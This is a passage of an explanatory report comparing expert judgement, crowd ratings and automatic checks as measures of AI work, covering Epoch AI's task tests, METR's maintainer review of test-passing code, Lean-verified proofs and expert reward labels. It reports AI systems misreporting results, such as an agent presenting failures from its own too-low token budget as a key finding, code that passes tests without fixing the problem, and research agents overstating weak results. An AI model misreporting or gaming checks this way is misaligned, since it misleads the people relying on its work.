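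Asking for ratings later could catch some of the faults that appear only in use. Surge AI, which supplies human ratings, has experts judge answers weeks after they sent the requests, when they often know how things turned out. The company has a commercial interest in arguing that quick public votes are inadequate. Still, a patient's response to a treatment is better evidence of the answer's quality than the physician's first impression.

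## Professional work judged by the people who would use it

People who commission professional work have to publish it, send it to a client or build on it. They know what they wanted and can usually check whether they got it, so their judgments are good evidence of how well AI systems serve experts, though not of whether the systems serve laypeople better.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October version of the test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had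 one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch scored the work against rubrics describing what it expects from its employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, consider this a failure because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

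*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for newer models, again graded by hand. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models met Epoch's separate standard for contractors when they analysed a data center. Whether an AI serves an expert well can therefore depend on the role it is meant to fill, even when the work is the same.

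The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record at the time (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Automatically graded benchmarks may miss much of what Epoch's staff care about, but the evidence for this is limited because there are few tasks. With 11 tasks, as in October, one task falling from a perfect score to zero would lower a model's average by 9 points.

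Epoch's choice of tasks also makes failure more likely. In October, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If an organisation drops tasks once AI can do them, the remaining ones will make AI look less useful to experts than it is.

### An experiment with a mistaken finding

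One of the October tasks shows what a specialist might reject in work that looks finished. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment, a small trial before a larger study, to evaluate other AI models. It set up the experiment, ran the models and reported its findings. The models under test returned an answer in 78% of the runs.

The other 22% returned nothing because GPT-6 Astra had set the token budget, the limit on how much text a model may produce, too low. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If the cut-offs were random, a model able to solve 70% of the problems would have appeared to solve only 55% (0.78 × 0.70). Models that reason at length before answering would probably have been cut off more often, so the ranking of the models could also have been wrong.

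A reader without research experience would probably find the report convincing, since it contains a clear result and a number to support it. A researcher would want to know why so many runs had come back empty, but would have to check the settings and the raw output to find out, because the report gives a plausible explanation for them. The fault is like the wrong dose of warfarin, except that even an expert could miss it if they read only the final document.

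The model's faults were easier to see in a graphic design task. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, and the model crammed too much information into its chart. An Epoch designer given the same task chose which facts to leave out and made a clean, simple chart. Someone who counted the facts on each chart might prefer the model's version, much as crowd raters preferred long answers with errors to short correct ones.

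### Why a high average can mean no usable work

A model can meet most of a rubric and still produce work an employer would reject. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 82% of the time will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. A model that meets each one 65% of the time will meet all ten about 1% of the time. Hong and colleagues add that the items a model meets may be the easier ones. They found, for instance, that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

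Partly finished work is valuable only if correcting it takes less time than starting again. An employee who receives the pilot experiment has to discover that the budget was too low, run the experiment again and rewrite the conclusions. A specialist may therefore be dissatisfied with an answer that meets most of the criteria, while someone who wanted a rough idea of how to run an experiment might find it very useful.

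Having models check their own work may not solve this problem. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. In research tasks, they also reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These weaknesses may be connected, since a model that rates its first draft above a specialist's version is less likely to revise it. The preference would also harm training, because a developer who used such a model as a grader would reward the drafts that Epoch's staff rejected. GPT-5.5 also favoured its own answers when it judged responses to physicians' questions.

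### Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer

In software, researchers can compare an automatic check with a specialist's judgement of the same work. Many programs are open source, which means anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a pull request. The project's maintainers, the programmers responsible for it, decide whether to merge the change into the main version.

Tests check whether the changed program produces the expected results. A maintainer also has to consider whether the code is easy to read, follows the project's conventions and will cause trouble later. Suppose a program calculates delivery dates wrongly in leap years. A model could fix this by copying the date function and correcting the copy. The tests would pass, but the project would now have two date functions, and a programmer who later changes one might forget the other. A maintainer would probably ask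 for a simpler fix.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automated grading with review by project maintainers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects that grades solutions with tests rather than a language model. METR took attempts at 95 of these problems by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It paid four active maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 of the models' changes as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

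METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%, so maintainers' decisions can vary considerably, even on good work. Many of the rejections probably concerned small points, because the maintainers judged the average human change to be about 90% of the way to acceptable.

By METR's figures, 100 attempts by the models would have produced roughly these results:

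| Outcome | Attempts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 56 |
| Passed the tests, and a maintainer accepted the change | 21 |
| Passed the tests, but a maintainer asked for changes | 35 |
| Failed the tests | 44 |

The maintainers therefore accepted about three in eight (37.5%) of the AI changes that passed the tests. METR adjusts for the maintainers' strictness by dividing this rate by the 68% acceptance rate for human changes. The result is about 55%, which is why METR says that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that pass. The 68% is based on only 47 human changes and could be off by about 13 points in either direction, so the adjusted rate could be anywhere from 46% to 68%.

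The review was not entirely realistic. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. METR told them not to penalise missing tests, which made the review easier for the models. But the models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their changes after a maintainer comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

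An earlier METR review covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff judged the code. Its tasks were much harder. The original human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study, so the two reviews' results are not directly comparable.

### Why maintainers rejected the changes

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, such as code that was long-winded or broke the project's style rules. Some changes solved the problem but damaged another part of the program. Others did not properly solve the problem, although they had passed the tests.

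Comparing the models helps test the idea that training makes answers worse in ways that graders miss. If developers rewarded models only for passing tests, code quality should stagnate or decline while test scores rise. METR's results are mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its code passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, passed the tests on 63 of 95 problems, only three more than Claude Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in code quality. Faults that the tests don't detect can therefore become less common, perhaps because the developer also rewarded good code in some other way.

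GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems, almost the same number as these two Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse. As with the two models that nearly tied on Epoch's index, specialists could see a difference that an automatic measure did not show. The result also suggests that AI developers can influence this difference, though METR's study does not show which of their decisions mattered.

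METR estimates that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference is not statistically significant at the usual level. When METR looked only at models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. A reliable difference would support the idea that training increasingly favors what the tests can detect.

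Tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it had audited did this. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not every valid way to solve the problem. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one problem. Both findings can be true if the overly strict tests are mostly in the nine projects METR did not cover, or in problems it did not check.

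### A benchmark for acceptable code

Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, has built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models can already write correct code, but that it is still unclear whether they can write good code. For each task, an agent works alone from a copy of a real project and a description of one problem.

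Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how an earlier version of the benchmark graded code. Hidden tests checked the code, and maintainers wrote a rubric covering whether the code behaved correctly, left other features intact, built cleanly and followed the project's conventions.

FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched on October 27, 2026, again grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model. The best models therefore still fall well short of this standard on difficult problems, more than a year after the newest model in METR's study came out.

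The benchmark deliberately uses hard problems, so its score does not estimate how often programmers get acceptable code in everyday work. The score also can't be compared with METR's figures, which come from different and mostly smaller tasks. Epoch, which reviews other organisations' benchmarks, said it did not have enough information to judge version 1.1. Cognition sells coding tools and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has no obvious reason to make such tools look worse than they are.

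### Evidence that precise requests get better work

Epoch found that, among its own tasks, the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that required judgement, such as designing an informative experiment or interpreting results. This is nearly the opposite of the original claim that AI systems do worse as a request becomes more exact. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

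All of these requests came from experts, so the comparison removes the usual difference in who is asking. It does not isolate the effect of precision, because the tasks also differed in other ways. Designing an experiment may be harder than analysing data, however well someone describes the task. Companies also have far more examples of code to train on than of good research plans.

The same difficulty affects a comparison between two programming benchmarks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports two possible reasons, suggested by METR, why agents do better on the MirrorCode benchmark than on METR's own tasks. Either MirrorCode helps by giving agents a "precise, checkable specification", or AI companies already train their models on similar tasks. These reasons could also reinforce each other, since tasks with a precise specification are the easiest to turn into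 training material. If so, precise requests would get better answers because precision makes automatic rewards possible during training, with software that a machine has proved correct as the extreme case.

OpenAI's GDPval paper (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the request. Professionals in 44 occupations created GDPval's assignments from their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In one experiment, the models did worse when the researchers cut context from the briefs, so precision helped, at least when it meant information about the task.

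One would expect this result if the professionals judged both versions by the same standard. A shorter brief nominally permits more answers, but it doesn't change what a lawyer or an accountant considers acceptable, and it gives the model less information about what that is. The result also agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that models identified GDPval assignments far more often when the opening request was detailed.

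More detail doesn't always help, though. The checklists in the cancer care study added instructions but no facts about the patient, whereas cutting context from a GDPval brief can remove facts that a model can't get elsewhere.

Professional judgements also involve taste. The podcast Justified Posteriors argues that subjective preferences play a large part in GDPval's comparisons, and that many kinds of work therefore have no objective winner. The maintainers rejected a third of the human changes, which supports this. A more detailed brief can help with taste only if its writer knows what they will like and can describe it.

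### What experts expect but do not write down

A request can look precise and still leave out most of what an expert will judge the answer by. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, gives the example of a client called Anna. She moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An agent correctly told her that, on either date, she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break that can exempt up to $250,000 of profit.

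The agent left out a deadline that Anna had not asked about. Under the usual rules, a seller must have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. For a sale in August 2027, the five years begin in August 2022, which gives Anna exactly two years of residence before she moved out. If she sells after August 2027, she no longer qualifies. A sale planned for January 2027 would leave her about seven months for delays. If she missed the deadline and would otherwise have used the full exemption, she would owe an extra $37,500 at a tax rate of 15%.

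Anna's question seems precise because she names two dates and asks her adviser to choose between them. The agent's answer was correct and would probably satisfy her, but an experienced tax adviser would consider it incomplete, because property sales often fall through or take longer than planned. Here the lay client gets the worse service without noticing. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that such gaps exist, but anyone who knows the rule can check the example.

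The same problem affects requests between experts. A programmer who reports a bug to an open-source project rarely explains how the project names its functions or when it tolerates repeated code. Other contributors learn this from the existing code and maintainers' comments on their earlier changes. OpenAI similarly points out that the problem descriptions in coding benchmarks were originally part of long exchanges between people, so a description taken out of context may not match the code that the project finally accepted.

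Suppose a bug report states two requirements, the maintainer applies eight more that the report doesn't mention, and a model meets each stated requirement 95% of the time. With the average drop that Yang and colleagues found for omitted requirements, the model would meet each unstated one about 74% of the time. It would then satisfy the maintainer on all ten only about 8% of the time (0.95² × 0.74⁸).

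If the maintainer wrote down all ten requirements and the model still met each one 95% of the time, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time. But if the longer list lowered accuracy by 19%, as it could in the same study, the model would meet each requirement 77% of the time and all ten about 7%. The maintainer would then have gained nothing by writing the requirements down, although a more capable model should come closer to 60%. Whether precision helps an expert may therefore depend mainly on how many requirements the model can handle at once.

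Writing everything down can also be impossible. Epoch's designer could probably explain why the cluttered chart was bad after seeing it, but might not have thought to rule out each of its faults in advance. Examples can also convey such standards, but Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still missed what they had in common. Hong and colleagues also report that models were bad at picking up patterns from examples.

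In ordinary work, experts solve this problem by commenting on a draft. A maintainer can ask for a fix to use the existing date function, and an editor can ask for half as many labels on a chart. METR's maintainers wrote such comments, but the models never received them, and Epoch's models also had only one attempt. METR expects that better prompts could resolve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards. If that is right, these tests underestimate how useful AI is to a specialist who has time to reply. They would underestimate it less for a client like Anna, who could also reply but would not know to ask about August 2027.

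## Formal proofs and verified software

Mathematicians can state a request so exactly that a computer can decide whether an answer meets it. AI systems have done some of their best work on such requests, which suggests that precision is not what makes them fail.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, which means that people use it to write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians and likes it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of verified mathematics. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

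```
theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a theorem that Lean already contains. If it cited the matching theorem about multiplication instead, Lean would report an error.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It ignores comments, so a confident note that a step is obvious doesn't affect the check. Crowd raters, by contrast, missed more errors when an answer sounded authoritative.

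The kernel can still contain bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Users therefore run important proofs through several independently written checkers. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being explicitly told to.

### Training on checked results

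A developer can use the checker's verdict as a reward, with 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. Suppose that 1% of a model's proofs are valid, 59% are fluent but invalid, and 40% are obviously broken. Suppose also that lay raters can't tell the first two kinds apart and give both a reward of 1. In the idealised version of RLHF, with β at 5, training would change the model's output as follows:

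| Kind of proof | Before training | After training on ratings | After training on the checker's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1% | 1.7% | 60% |
| Fluent but invalid | 59% | 97.9% | 24% |
| Obviously broken | 40% | 0.4% | 16% |

Training on ratings almost eliminates obviously broken proofs but mostly replaces them with fluent invalid ones. Training with the checker makes only valid proofs more common, because a fluent mistake scores no higher than a clumsy one.

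Rewards from a proof checker teach a model nothing if it never finds a valid proof, because every attempt scores 0. A developer would then have to start with easier problems. The check must also cover the whole task. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, its programs became harder to read without becoming much more reliable.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

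The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to other numbers, including complex ones, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, the hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year and that almost all of them are wrong.

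On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and had no accompanying paper.

Claude needed more than one request to find this proof. Anthropic had earlier asked it to tackle the hypothesis, and it failed but produced a related result. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began the later search with an easier version of the setting, then steered it towards one where he thought two ideas could be combined. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that Alpöge considers essential. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October, most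 of them from a single prompt. An exact request can therefore be enough for some problems, but this one also needed an expert's judgement about where to look.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.
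2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 of its modules compiled without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

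No person could have done the fourth check by reading. At one line per second, 17 million lines would take more than six months without a break. An unchecked proof of this length would almost certainly contain a mistake. Even if a model averaged only one error per million lines, with errors occurring independently, the chance of no errors would be e⁻¹⁷, or about one in 24 million.

The proof meets the stated request, but mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects distilling the ideas to take years. Explanation is an unstated requirement, and Lean cannot check it.

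### Security proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification can also show that software has certain properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that this used to take years of expert effort. It describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

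The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing can test only a sample of the possible inputs, since an input of just 100 bytes can take about 10²⁴¹ different values, but a proof can cover all of them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that the programs meet these specifications, using Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. The proofs total about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

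EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the tests never reach, so they don't show that the 123 libraries are secure as a whole.

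These proofs also don't generally show that a library does its job. An image library that turned every photograph black could satisfy a no-crash specification. Claude did prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard, but in that case the standard had already defined correct behaviour.

Proofs can also leave out software that a program depends on. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a tester who ran a program proved correct in Lean 105 million times. The tester found no memory errors in the application code but found two bugs outside the scope of the proofs, at least one of them in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need.

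### Why a check matters more than precision

These achievements make it unlikely that precision itself causes models to fail. A more likely cause is that developers and users often can't reliably check whether an answer meets the request.

But being checkable is not enough either. Even the best model often failed Vasileva's essay requests, although they were also precise and a program could check every constraint. A likely reason for the difference is that a model writing in Lean can submit a proof, read the error message and try again, whereas Vasileva checked the essays only after the models had finished.

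Repeated attempts are useful when the checker can identify a success. A model that writes a valid proof 1% of the time has a 95% chance of producing at least one in 300 independent attempts, and the checker will find it. A lay rater given the same 300 proofs might choose the most fluent one. Checking could therefore explain much of the models' success in mathematics, even if they had no special training on proofs.

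A program can check only part of what most expert requests ask for. It could count the words and causes in an answer to the physician with the tired patient, and perhaps look up drug interactions in a database, but it could not easily decide whether the causes are in the right order for this patient. Automatic checks miss much of what the expert wants, as they did for the maintainers who rejected code that had passed its tests.

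### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Someone also has to confirm that a formal statement says what the expert meant. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes. One way to express this is that for every number n there is a number p that is larger than n and prime:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

Now suppose that whoever writes the statement uses the symbol for "implies" instead of the one for "and":

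```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → Nat.Prime p
```

This means that for every n there is a number p that is prime *if* it is larger than n. Choosing p = 0 always works because 0 is never larger than a natural number, so the condition never applies. Lean would accept a correct one-line proof of this, but the mathematician would learn nothing about primes from it.

Mistakes that make a formal statement false do less harm than mistakes that make it too easy, because the author will get stuck instead of getting a proof, and may notice the mistake. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, gives an example. A formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will compile.

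Mismatches occur in practice. Xena reports that OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily assume that the main result had been checked.

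The amount of reading needed to rule out a mismatch varies greatly. The Riemann hypothesis needs only a short definition in a library that experts have already vetted. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra known for its very long proof. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important definitions carefully.

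Machine checking therefore greatly reduces the work that requires an expert but does not eliminate it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification and its assumptions becomes the bottleneck. A layperson who asks an AI system to prove that an app is safe might get a perfect proof, but could not tell whether "safe" meant that the app protects their data or only that it does not crash.

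### Whether the skill carries over

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that most tests of AI research ability use tasks where success is easy to verify, and so reveal little about open-ended work.

Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use per paper, plus computing power for experiments. They completed all the engineering without human help. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

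The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantive findings. Their AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

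This suggests that skill in checkable engineering did not come with good research judgement. However, the study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have also been released since. Kapoor and Narayanan helped write the study, so it is not independent support for their view.

A single round of tests also can't show that a gap is growing, and even a growing gap may partly reflect how the work is scored. Suppose a model's success rate on single checkable tasks rises from 50% to 80%, and a research paper needs ten independent things to go right, each with that same success rate. The share of acceptable papers would rise only from 0.1% to 11%, so the gap would widen from 50 to 69 points even though the model had improved equally at both kinds of work.

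Some results suggest a smaller divide. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The task was long and had many practical obstacles, but the agent needed human help only once, when it could no longer find some credentials it had stored. On Epoch AI's own work, the best average score rose by 17 points between October and November, though judgement remained a weak point. Claude's late suggestion in the Riemann proof also seems closer to judgement than to routine checking, although Lean later confirmed that it worked.

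None of these results shows where the ability came from. To test whether skill at checkable tasks carries over, researchers could train two copies of a model, adding tasks such as Lean proofs to the training of only one. Specialists could then compare the copies' open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it.

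## Training on feedback from experts

Most requests have no tool that can check the answers automatically, as Lean does for proofs, so someone has to judge the answers or write down what a good one contains. When developers hire specialists for this work, they usually change several other things at the same time. The specialists may get more pay, more time, stricter instructions and different questions, any of which could improve their labels.

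Collecting more labels can make up for less accurate raters. Suppose a specialist picks the better of two answers 85% of the time and a lay rater 70%. If lay raters make mistakes independently, a majority of seven is right 87% of the time, so a developer could replace each specialist with seven laypeople. Adding lay raters doesn't help when they are wrong more often than right, as with the polished answer that gets the warfarin dose wrong.

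### Experts and crowd workers on the same answers

MultiPref, one of the two datasets behind the earlier figures on disputed preferences, holds several of these things constant. Each of its 10,461 comparisons has judgments from two ordinary crowd workers and two people screened for expertise in the subject, all on the same five-point scale.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts' judgments with crowd workers'. The two experts disagreed in 50.1% of comparisons. Where they agreed, the two crowd workers also agreed about 55% of the time, so both groups were unanimous in 2,885 comparisons. The groups gave different verdicts in 23.6% of these 2,885 comparisons, including 9.2% in which they chose opposite winners. In the other conflicting cases, one group called a tie.

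Ordinary variation between raters could explain most of this apparent evidence that experts see things crowd workers miss. Suppose all four raters came from the same population, and each gave the most popular verdict (A, B or a tie) two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. Two raters would then agree in half of the comparisons, as the experts did. When the raters within each pair agreed, the two pairs would still give different verdicts about 20% of the time and pick opposite winners up to 10% of the time. These last two figures would be somewhat lower if some comparisons were easier than others, which leaves room for a modest effect of expertise.

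Jha's results for a second dataset, MT-Bench, also suggest caution. The benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts judged the same answers. Both groups had expertise, yet their verdicts differed in 30.5% of the 246 cases where each group was unanimous, and they chose opposite winners in 8.5%.

Averaging removed most of the disagreement in MultiPref, and both groups of raters ranked its six models in the same order. Jha estimates that changing the raters would change the order in 28% of repeated samples, and in 86% with ten models. A reward model, however, learns from individual verdicts rather than from averages.

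The obvious next step would be to train one reward model on the experts' verdicts and another on the crowd's. Jha did not do this, and there seems to be no published comparison. *RE-PO* (2025) trained models on MultiPref and got better results by giving less weight to raters whose labels seemed unreliable. But it estimated the reliability of each of the 227 raters separately and did not compare experts with crowd workers.

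Jha also tested three open-weight models as automated graders. They agreed with the crowd's majority verdict 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority verdict. The gap was smallest for the most consistent grader, and combining the verdicts differently narrowed it for all three. The tendency to judge like laypeople that dietitians and psychologists found in GPT-4 may therefore persist in some newer graders, but in a weaker form.

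### NVIDIA's specialist raters

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project at the chip maker NVIDIA, in which more than 6,400 people compared over 40,000 pairs of answers. Raters of science and mathematics requests needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of requests in other languages had to be fluent in them. Requirements for general requests were lower. Three to five people judged each pair and briefly explained their choice. They could search the web but not use language models.

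The reported agreement between raters is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. But for each pair of answers, the researchers first kept only the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose five raters give −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, where −3 means answer A is much better and 3 means answer B is much better. The dataset keeps 2, 2 and 3 and omits the two ratings that favored A. Using unfiltered labels, Zhang and colleagues calculated a kappa of only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's previous dataset. NVIDIA reported 0.88 for HelpSteer2 after similar filtering.

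Even after filtering, specialists agreed only about as much as the general raters did. Kappa was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general requests.

Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on different parts of the data and tested whether each model preferred correct answers to incorrect ones. Guessing would score 50% on both benchmarks:

| Source of the labels | Pairs collected | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, wrong answer longer or more formatted | JudgeBench |
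|---|---|---|---|---|
| General raters | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Science specialists | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Software engineers | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| All three | 32,413 | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |

The labels from science specialists worked about as well as those from general raters, with roughly a quarter as many pairs. This could be due to the specialists' expertise, or science requests could be more useful for training a reward model. To find out, NVIDIA would have had to give the science requests to general raters as well.

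The reward model trained on the engineers' labels could barely recognise a correct answer when the wrong one was longer or better formatted. It was also worse at judging code than the model trained on science labels, scoring 65.5% against 68.5% on RM-Bench's code questions and 54.8% against 66.7% on JudgeBench's. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they told the engineers to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmarks count only correctness. If so, the instructions mattered more than the engineers' ability to find bugs.

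Training on the combined labels did not remove the preference for length either. The reward model chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long.

NVIDIA then used reward models to train Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. The reward model from the table's last row raised Llama's score on the Arena Hard benchmark from 62.4 to 87.0. An older NVIDIA reward model, from the HelpSteer2 project, raised it to 80.7, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on the new specialists. On WildBench, a set of difficult everyday requests, the new reward model raised the score from 52.5 to 60.0, and the old one raised it to 58.9.

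Automated graders marked all of these answers, so the results do not show whether a scientist or an engineer would find the trained model more useful. The graders may also have rewarded style. A reward model trained only on the other languages had the best score on RM-Bench (82.4%) and was much less influenced by length, but it raised the Arena Hard score only to 69.8. However, its training requests were different, which could also explain the smaller gain.

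### How a rubric becomes a reward

Unlike a comparison, a rubric records the reasons for a judgement, and a developer can reuse it for every answer the model writes to a request. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe how to train on rubrics:

1. A language model or a specialist writes criteria for one request and gives each a weight. (Gunjal and colleagues mostly used a language model.)
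2. The model writes several answers to the request (16 in their experiments).
3. An automated grader checks every answer against every criterion and records 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.
4. The reward for an answer is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
5. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

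Here is a short rubric for the physician's request about the tired patient on warfarin, applied to two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Terse, correct answer | Polished answer with a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dose is safe for this patient | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Iron deficiency comes first | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Each cause has a next test | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Each treatment has a current guideline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
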